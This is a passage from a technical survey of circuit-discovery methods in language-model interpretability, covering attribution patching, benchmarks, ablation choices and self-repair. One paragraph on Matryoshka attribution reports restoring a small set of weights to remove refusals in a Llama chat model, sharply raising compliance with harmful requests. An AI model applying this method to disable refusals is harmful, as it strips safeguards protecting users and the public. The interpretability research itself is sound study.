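Hanna and colleagues addressed both the flat gradients and this restriction with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted input embeddings. They used five blends, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the correlation between its scores and the results of real patching was consistently above 0.8 and always higher than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

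The difference shows up in faithfulness, which here means the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers when everything outside it is corrupted. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" → "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. One reason is that the task depends on the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP, unlike the other methods, did not score highly.

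Scores from real patching produced the best circuits on the indirect-object task, where those circuits quickly passed 0.8 while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. But when the task was to name a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), a 2,000-edge circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence recovered all of the model's performance, and no circuit from real patching scores came as close. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have done so by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

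### Where the estimates go wrong

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses components that matter. The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others, and a function called the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, as min(1, a) is at a = 3. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

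The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the indirect effect is estimated at −9.9, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. This adds one backward pass per layer.

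Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needs to find and confirm the most important components by patching them in order of estimated effect, rather than how well the estimates correlate with real patching. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than any gradient-free method they tried, and AtP* found important components that plain attribution patching had missed. They recommend the full AtP* method mainly for single pairs of prompts, because averaging over many pairs already reduces cancellation. A single patching run reveals an overestimate, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never be tested, so they also patch random subsets of the untested components to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

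Relevance propagation changes the rules of the backward pass. One common rule replaces the slope of a nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. For min(1, a) at a = 3, the ratio is 1/3, so the estimated effect of changing a to 0 is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. But for a change from 3 to 1, the estimate is 2/3 when the true effect is 0. *RelP* (2025) applies such rules to patching and needs no more passes than attribution patching. Across 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models, its scores correlated better with real patching than attribution patching's did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

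In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to the network's response downstream of the patched component. The first term the tangent leaves out is the curvature of m along the change in activation. They measured this curvature through the whole network and found it 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is consistent with the attention fix in AtP*, because queries and keys feed straight into the softmax, while Zhang and Wang tested whole heads and MLP neurons.

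Their correction adds the missing term, either once or in several smaller steps along the path. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
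| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

A single correction requires two backward passes for each head, and either of the multi-step methods requires ten. In Pythia-410M, the changes in activation were so large that one correction made the estimates worse. A correction would make no difference for min(1, a), because the curvature at a = 3 is zero. Factual recall remained hard for every method, with errors of about 40 per cent in Gemma even after correction, so gradient estimates are a weak basis for claims about where that model recalls facts.

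Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it to 12th.

### A shared benchmark

Until 2025, most papers tested their methods on their own choice of tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and measures. It has four tasks (identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It also includes a fifth model, trained to contain a known circuit.

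The first track tests methods that find circuits. Let m be the logit difference, N the full model, C a circuit, and ∅ the model with every component replaced by its value on another input. Faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

so 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model. The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. A circuit that outperforms the full model gains on CPR and loses on CMD.

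EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Real patching of each edge, which was too slow for the larger models, gave mixed results. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it had the best CMD, 0.02, just ahead of 0.03 for EAP and EAP-IG. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, its CMD was 0.49, against 0.15 for EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG. In the model with a known circuit, real patching ranked an edge inside the circuit above one outside it only 28 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 73 per cent for EAP. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run real patching on too few examples. They also point out that the effect of removing each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing thousands together, which would be a problem even for a perfect estimator.

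The other track concerns where a model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. If a researcher has correctly identified the features of the residual stream that represent the carry, copying those features from a run on "30+47", which has no carry, into a run on "17+25" should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the proportion of such predictions that come true.

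The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions to make these predictions succeed. For the carry in Llama, its average score across layers was 54 per cent. Selecting from the stream's original coordinates scored 47 per cent, and selecting from features that a separate network had learned without using the hypothesis scored 38 per cent. Because DAS trains on the hypothesis itself, its success shows that some subspace can play the role of the carry, but is weaker evidence that the network uses that subspace as a unit.

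Later that year, entrants in a competition on the benchmark improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). EAP-IG is still a common choice. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as the default among the thirteen algorithms in its software library.

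### Learning to rank and learning to search

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train a ranking of the components directly. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a number k at random.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting higher weights.
3. Run the network with each component's activation set to a mixture of its normal value and its value on another input, in proportion to its weight.
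4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the network keeps its original answer more strongly.

Since k varies during training, a single ranking has to work at every circuit size, and each circuit contains the smaller ones. After one plain gradient step, the method's expected scores are the same as a form of integrated gradients. Further training takes into account how components act together. The number of passes depends on the length of training, which was 5,000 steps in some experiments, and not on the number of components. The rankings of heads and MLP blocks were similar to those from real patching.

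Matryoshka attribution leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits far outperform the model they are supposed to explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR, and on a second measure, which rewards small circuits that still give the right answer, their standard method was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which compares Matryoshka attribution with a rival method, attributes most of its lead on CPR to this overshoot. Matryoshka attribution also had the worst match to the full model's behaviour in that comparison, which is unsurprising because training rewarded a larger logit difference. A circuit that gives the right answer more strongly than the model does must omit components that weaken that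 answer, and those are part of the model's computation too.

The same technique can rank weights. Arora and colleagues used it to look for the weights responsible for refusals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and restored the weights it chose to their values before chat training. Restoring 1 per cent of the weights raised the model's score on a test of compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on school mathematics barely changed (81.0 to 79.5). Restoring the 1 per cent chosen by a gradient method raised compliance to 59.5 but reduced the score for following instructions from 74.7 to 47.5. The learned ranking therefore separated refusal from other abilities much better, which is good evidence that the weights it chose matter to refusal in particular.

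Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy, a small network that chooses actions, to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, removes edges in batches, and earns rewards for making the circuit smaller while keeping it faithful. After training on twelve variants of three tasks, it found circuits for seven new tasks without further training. Its circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named for six of these tasks.

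The table compares the circuits from three methods on four tasks. All the circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.9 or more. The policy had been trained on the first two tasks and was briefly trained further on the others.

| Task | ACDC: edges (forward passes) | EAP-IG: edges | Learned policy: edges (forward passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
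| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |

The policy does not yet save computation in practice, because training it took about 600,000 forward passes and the extra training for each new task took about 40,000 more. But its choices show that ranking edges by score can miss many that matter. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and removing them reduced faithfulness on nine of ten tasks. As the table shows, a circuit of either 108 or 3,000 edges can reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on the syllogism task, so reaching that level does not show which edges make up the mechanism.

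### What a good estimate establishes

A gradient score approximates the result of an intervention, so even a perfectly accurate score supports only the conclusions that the intervention would. It depends on the same prompts, output measure and replacement values. Like the intervention, it also gives different results for noising and denoising at AND and OR gates. An AND gate computes A × B, so the gradient with respect to A is B. If both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, A scores 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, which are exactly the results of noising and denoising A alone. An OR gate computes A + B − A × B, so the gradient is 1 − B and the two scores swap.

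Averaging the gradient while A and B move together from 0 to 1 gives A a score of 1/2 at both gates, so it detects A each time but can't distinguish AND from OR. It also no longer estimates the effect of patching A alone. EAP-IG likewise changes everything together, because it blends whole inputs. That may be why its circuits can be more faithful than those from real patching, even though its estimates are not consistently more accurate.

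A better estimate doesn't help to choose the components either. In the earlier example, the output h₁ + h₂ is linear, so attribution patching towards zero is exact, but its scores still change with the axes, as ablation scores do.

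## How results change with the replacement, the metric and the sample

A patching or attribution score depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, what replaces the activation, how they measure the output and which examples they use. Several studies have varied these choices while keeping the model fixed to see how much the results change.

### Corruption, metric and arithmetic

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the fact-tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with two ways of corrupting the prompt. They either added random noise, as Meng and colleagues had, or replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak hardly stood out, and the noise peak was two to five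 times as high. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the original peak was an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak. They also found that restoring several adjacent layers together gives a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone.

Noise can also break the mechanism under study. In GPT-2 small, one early head helps with the indirect-object task, normally by attending from the second occurrence of the repeated name to the first. Under noise this attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head's score made it wrongly appear to harm performance.

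Results also depend on the output measure. In a corrupted run, the right answer's probability may already be near zero, so a component that lowers it further barely changes it, although the logit difference can keep falling. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, they detected one of the circuit's two negative name movers using probability and both using the logit difference. They recommend replacing tokens and measuring the logit difference.

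A finished circuit's faithfulness score is just as sensitive. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that this figure changes under other reasonable procedures. Replacing individual edges rather than whole heads raised it to a median well above 100 per cent, although edge replacement matched the original hypothesis best. Replacing activations at every token position lowered it, as did using resampled values instead of means.

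Even the order of the arithmetic affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower score on their data.

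Faithfulness scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes are mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in output divided by the model's, so it can be very large when the model's change is small. If changing the prompt moves the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the score is 1,100 per cent, but the two changes differ by only 0.10.

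Some disagreements arise because the replacement helps define the task, and so which edges are necessary. On two tiny transformers with known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* traces this to the answer key, which listed the edges needed under zero ablation. One program computes the proportion of earlier characters that are "x", which requires each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping activations between inputs (resampling) preserves this information, and the edge that carries it looks unnecessary. Zeros delete the information, so the edge becomes necessary. Against a key made for resampling, ACDC and two other methods all scored perfectly.

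### States the network never enters

Other disagreements arise because the replacement does damage of its own. Suppose two heads, A and B, always have the same value, 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Later layers compute

output = A + B − 5·ReLU(A − B).

In normal operation A − B is zero, so the last term has no effect and the output is 2 or −2. Setting B to zero, which is also its mean if the two kinds of subject are equally common, makes A − B equal to 1 for a plural subject and changes the output from 2 to 1 − 5 = −4. The average squared error over both kinds of subject is 18.5, compared with 1 without the last term. Most of B's apparent importance therefore comes from a step that does nothing in the intact network. Resampling is even worse here, with an average squared error of 37, because it can produce the combination A = 1, B = −1, which never occurs in normal operation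 even though each value is normal by itself.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls this second kind of damage spoofing, as opposed to the deletion of information. Its remedy is to replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss with A set to a,

where the loss measures the distance from the full model's predictions on the task. In the example, the best constant for B is about 0.95, and the error falls to about 1.9. In a real network, gradient descent finds the constant. Because it is the same for every input, it carries no information about which input the network is processing. Zero, mean and resampling ablation also use values that don't depend on the input, and none can do better, since the average loss over several values is at least the loss at the best one. Any extra loss from those methods is therefore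 spoofing.

For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. Most of the loss from the other three methods was therefore in excess of the loss from optimal ablation.

Hand-found circuits also looked better under optimal ablation. The best indirect-object circuit of the same size was 29 per cent closer to the full model than the hand-found one, whereas under the other replacements even smaller circuits were about 85 per cent closer. In fact tracing, replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise localised the effect of attention at the last token more sharply. Restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2 per cent.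 For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the optimal constant, down from 7.0 per cent with noise.

Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a trained constant, is a good way to separate the effect of missing information from damage caused by the replacement. But the constant can still supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a name. When a circuit is tested this way, every component outside it is replaced with such a constant, so a high score shows what the circuit can do with well-chosen constants around it.

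### When the more faithful circuit is worse

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the higher score is really the better one. They compared circuits of equal size, and measured two things for each:

- Faithfulness, F, is how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts, by KL divergence. The connections outside the circuit carry resampled, mean or zero values.
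- Agreement, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with resampled values. For the Greater-Than task, Q is the share of correct answers instead.

They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q.

The first experiment used no search algorithm. It swapped some components of known circuits for components from outside the circuit. It covered four tasks with hand-found circuits and ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of networks trained to contain a known mechanism. With resampling for both measures, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of the pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks. With zeros for F, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, which is worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q 25.5 points lower on average.

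None of the replacements was the worst in every case. When Geng and colleagues compared the hand-found circuit for the indirect-object task with edited versions of it, F misranked 33.9 per cent of pairs when the replacement values were means, but only 3.9 per cent when they were zeros.

They then compared circuits from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs on the four hand-studied tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in Q among those pairs, in points.

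| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Most of the losses behind the resampling rates of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent are small. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a loss of one point is about three answers in 300. EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than had an average Q of 99.7 per cent, so they differed little on that measure. KL divergence also compares whole distributions, while Q measures only the answer, so the two can rank near-equal circuits differently without either being wrong.

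The evidence against zero replacement is much stronger. In the experiment with edited circuits, 10,607 of the 16,234 pairs misranked under zero replacement had a loss of five points or more, compared with 333 of the 2,879 misranked under resampling.

Q has a weakness too, because it also comes from runs with resampled activations. The jump on Greater-Than shows that zeros and resampling rank circuits very differently, but we can call the ranking under zeros wrong only if we trust resampling. Geng and colleagues give two reasons to trust it. The known circuits in the ten small models have a Q of 97 to 100 per cent, and Q generally falls as they swap out more of a known circuit. These results make Q a sensible measure, but it still depends on intervention. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

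They explain misranking by context distortion, meaning that the circuit's components receive inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact model. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of discovered circuits that F misranked in the same way on both sets of prompts, with a gap in Q of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but gave some of the connections outside them the signals from the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of connections.

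In 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that F had misranked under resampling, at least one choice reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections, typically the connections into a single component, was enough to reverse it.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that they make the ranking wrong. Fifty attempts should easily be enough to overturn a ranking between two similar circuits, and the result would mean much less if the same search overturned correct rankings as often. Geng and colleagues note that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself, so they don't offer restoration as a better score.

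### Different samples, different circuits

Earlier work found that EAP-IG returns noticeably different circuits for different samples of prompts from the same source. Wu and colleagues trace part of this variation to EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. Take the function min(1, a) again, with a rising from 0 to 3, but now suppose the whole rise happens in the first tenth of the path between the two inputs. The gradient is 1 for only a thirtieth of the path and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is 3 × 1/30 = 0.1, although the true effect is 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, which gives the correct value of 1.

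The comparison of the methods used four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. The overlap between the resulting circuits, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, was at least as high with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

The circuit found also depends on the wording of the prompts, and a better formula doesn't change that. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits. Since the number of templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

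But two circuits with different edges may still reflect the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five. The model must then produce the target. They drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four, and ran ACDC on three samples for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

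Repeated runs on the same band varied almost as much as runs on different bands, with an average overlap of 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The circuits had looked specialised because, in the largest model, only 15 per cent of all the edges found appeared in all five conditions.

Further tests suggested that the extra edges helped across conditions. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to those common to all, accuracy on the other conditions improved 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that condition. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between frequency bands gave further evidence of a shared computation.

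To check that their procedure could find a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different groups of components, and the procedure detected the difference. This makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing, although it doesn't rule out specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

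Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found the opposite problem, in which one circuit contains several mechanisms. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own task and −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two datasets scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, and nearly all its edges came from the two separate circuits. A researcher who thought the mixture was a single task would have had a faithful circuit and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

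They then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people or three. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit remained faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. A one-way failure may only mean that one variant needs part of the other's mechanism, so the 7 pairs in which both circuits failed are better evidence of distinct mechanisms. One-way failures could still be large. In a Qwen model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

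These findings are compatible. All nine pairs of variants of a sequence-copying task transferred in both directions, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding for copying. The failures came from the tasks involving indirect objects, boxes and, in two cases, addition. The mechanism sometimes seems to change with the structure of the problem, but not with the frequency of the words.

Edge overlap is a poor guide in either case, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Transfer is a better test, but the mixed circuit shows that transfer alone can't establish a single mechanism. Templates that share almost no edges, like those of Wu and colleagues, therefore need a transfer test before anyone concludes that they use separate mechanisms.

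### Controls with random networks and random circuits

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and proposes running each method on networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights. If the trained network has score T and B random networks have scores T₁ to T_B, then

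p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, none of which reaches T, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's experiments apply this test to probes. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing in every layer of the language model BERT, but they were not significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for the coordinates of place names in a small Pythia model gave a more positive result. Much of the information was already in the embeddings, but by the last layers, probes on the trained model clearly beat probes on copies with the same embeddings but random layers.

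*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* bases its claims about circuits on earlier studies, including work on toy models that found many incompatible circuits even in random networks. A random network also turns inputs into outputs, and some subset of its components may account for most of the difference between two outputs. High faithfulness is therefore evidence of a learned mechanism only if the same search finds less faithful circuits in random networks.

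A different control keeps the trained network and randomises the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. By the formula above, p is 1/101 for each circuit. But they didn't require the random edges to connect to one another, and a set of edges with no path from input to output is easy to beat. The edited circuits that Geng and colleagues used are harder to beat because they keep part of a working circuit.

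Controls can't choose between explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a network's output is A OR B, and A and B both copy the input. If a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero and checks only the output, a circuit with A alone, one with B alone and one with both are all perfectly faithful. Further interventions can separate them. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1 but the circuit with B alone predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

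### Practices that help

Some improvements are easy to make. If a circuit is defined as a set of edges, a researcher should keep only those edges when testing it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's components instead raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hid how much the selected edges left out. They also ran discovery on several samples and kept the edges that most runs selected, which improved accuracy by about five points. For mixed datasets, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples with similar attribution scores before looking for circuits, then testing whether the groups' circuits behave differently.

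Reporting several measures is also better than reporting one, and Seth and colleagues' software library computes six diagnostics alongside matched baselines. But measures taken from the same altered run can share its errors. Geng and colleagues compared discovered circuits for the hand-studied tasks and found that in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. The difference in Q was at least five points in only 144 of those 1,354 comparisons.

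Good practices can also conflict. Replacing one name with another keeps the network closer to its normal states than adding noise does, but it requires pairs of prompts that match almost token for token. Researchers usually make these pairs from templates, so the prompts cover a narrower range of language.

A result can also be stable across samples only because the search tests components in a fixed order. Suppose components A and B feed an OR gate, so either one is enough to activate it. A search that removes components one at a time and always tests B first will drop B and keep A, however many samples the researcher draws.

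## Components that compensate for one another

Removing all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference on the indirect-object task by only 5 per cent, although these heads normally copy the correct name to the output. Other components compensate for most of the loss.

### Backup heads

To find what was compensating for the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching with those heads removed. They picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the logits as the circuit's backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended mainly to the repeated name, and one seemed to follow the subject of each clause.

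In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the backups take over from the name movers on their own set of prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the compensation.

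But not all eight heads respond to the removal of the name movers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) tested each head with and without the name movers, using replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect either way. One of these three is in the same layer as two name movers and in the layer before the third name mover, so removing them cannot change its output. Other backups did respond. The effect of one grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Wang and colleagues had selected heads with a large direct effect after the removal, and a head can meet that condition even if its effect was just as large before.

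### Direct effect and total effect

Compensation shows up as a difference between a component's direct effect on a logit, which is what its own output adds, and its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect.

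If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A gap like this can appear even when no other component has taken over. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP reacts to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. Researchers call the MLP's subtraction erasure and the loss of that subtraction anti-erasure.

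*The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues, reports both kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

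Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training may occasionally break components and so favor robustness, but they call this a conjecture.

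Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They found it in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the compensation came from layer normalisation, which involves no learned response. Before the final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the model divides the stream by a scale proportional to its length. The output of a head that supports the model's prediction usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head contributes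 0.5. Without the head the logit would be 14.5, but if the smaller scale increases the remaining values by 2 per cent, it becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers this rescaling makes up for an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank about 91 per cent of the time when the output was resampled and every time when it was set to zero.

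Anti-erasure accounted for another part, often through a few neurons. In over 40 per cent of cases in Llama-7B, at least one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for 10 per cent or more of one head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensated changed with the prompt. For a head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

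However, rescaling does not explain most of the growth in the backup heads' effect. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale at its original value, about 80 per cent of that growth remained.

### Testing components together

Single-component scores can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup silent in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. A researcher has to change something else first to tell them apart.

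Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of components already known to matter. For every other component u, it computes

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place,

where the size is the change in the model's whole set of next-token predictions. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. With the three name movers as S, the method ranked a backup above a head outside the group 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score computed on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues used other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much, the figure fell to 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. The heads it finds are therefore specific to the loss of the name movers and don't simply become important whenever the model is damaged.

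Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups also made its response to losing the name movers more like the full model's. The gap between the two responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24. A cruder score, which ranked heads by their effect after the name movers were removed without subtracting their effect before, reduced the gap to 0.18. But removing the heads chosen by this score was a much poorer match for removing the known backups, so a small gap doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

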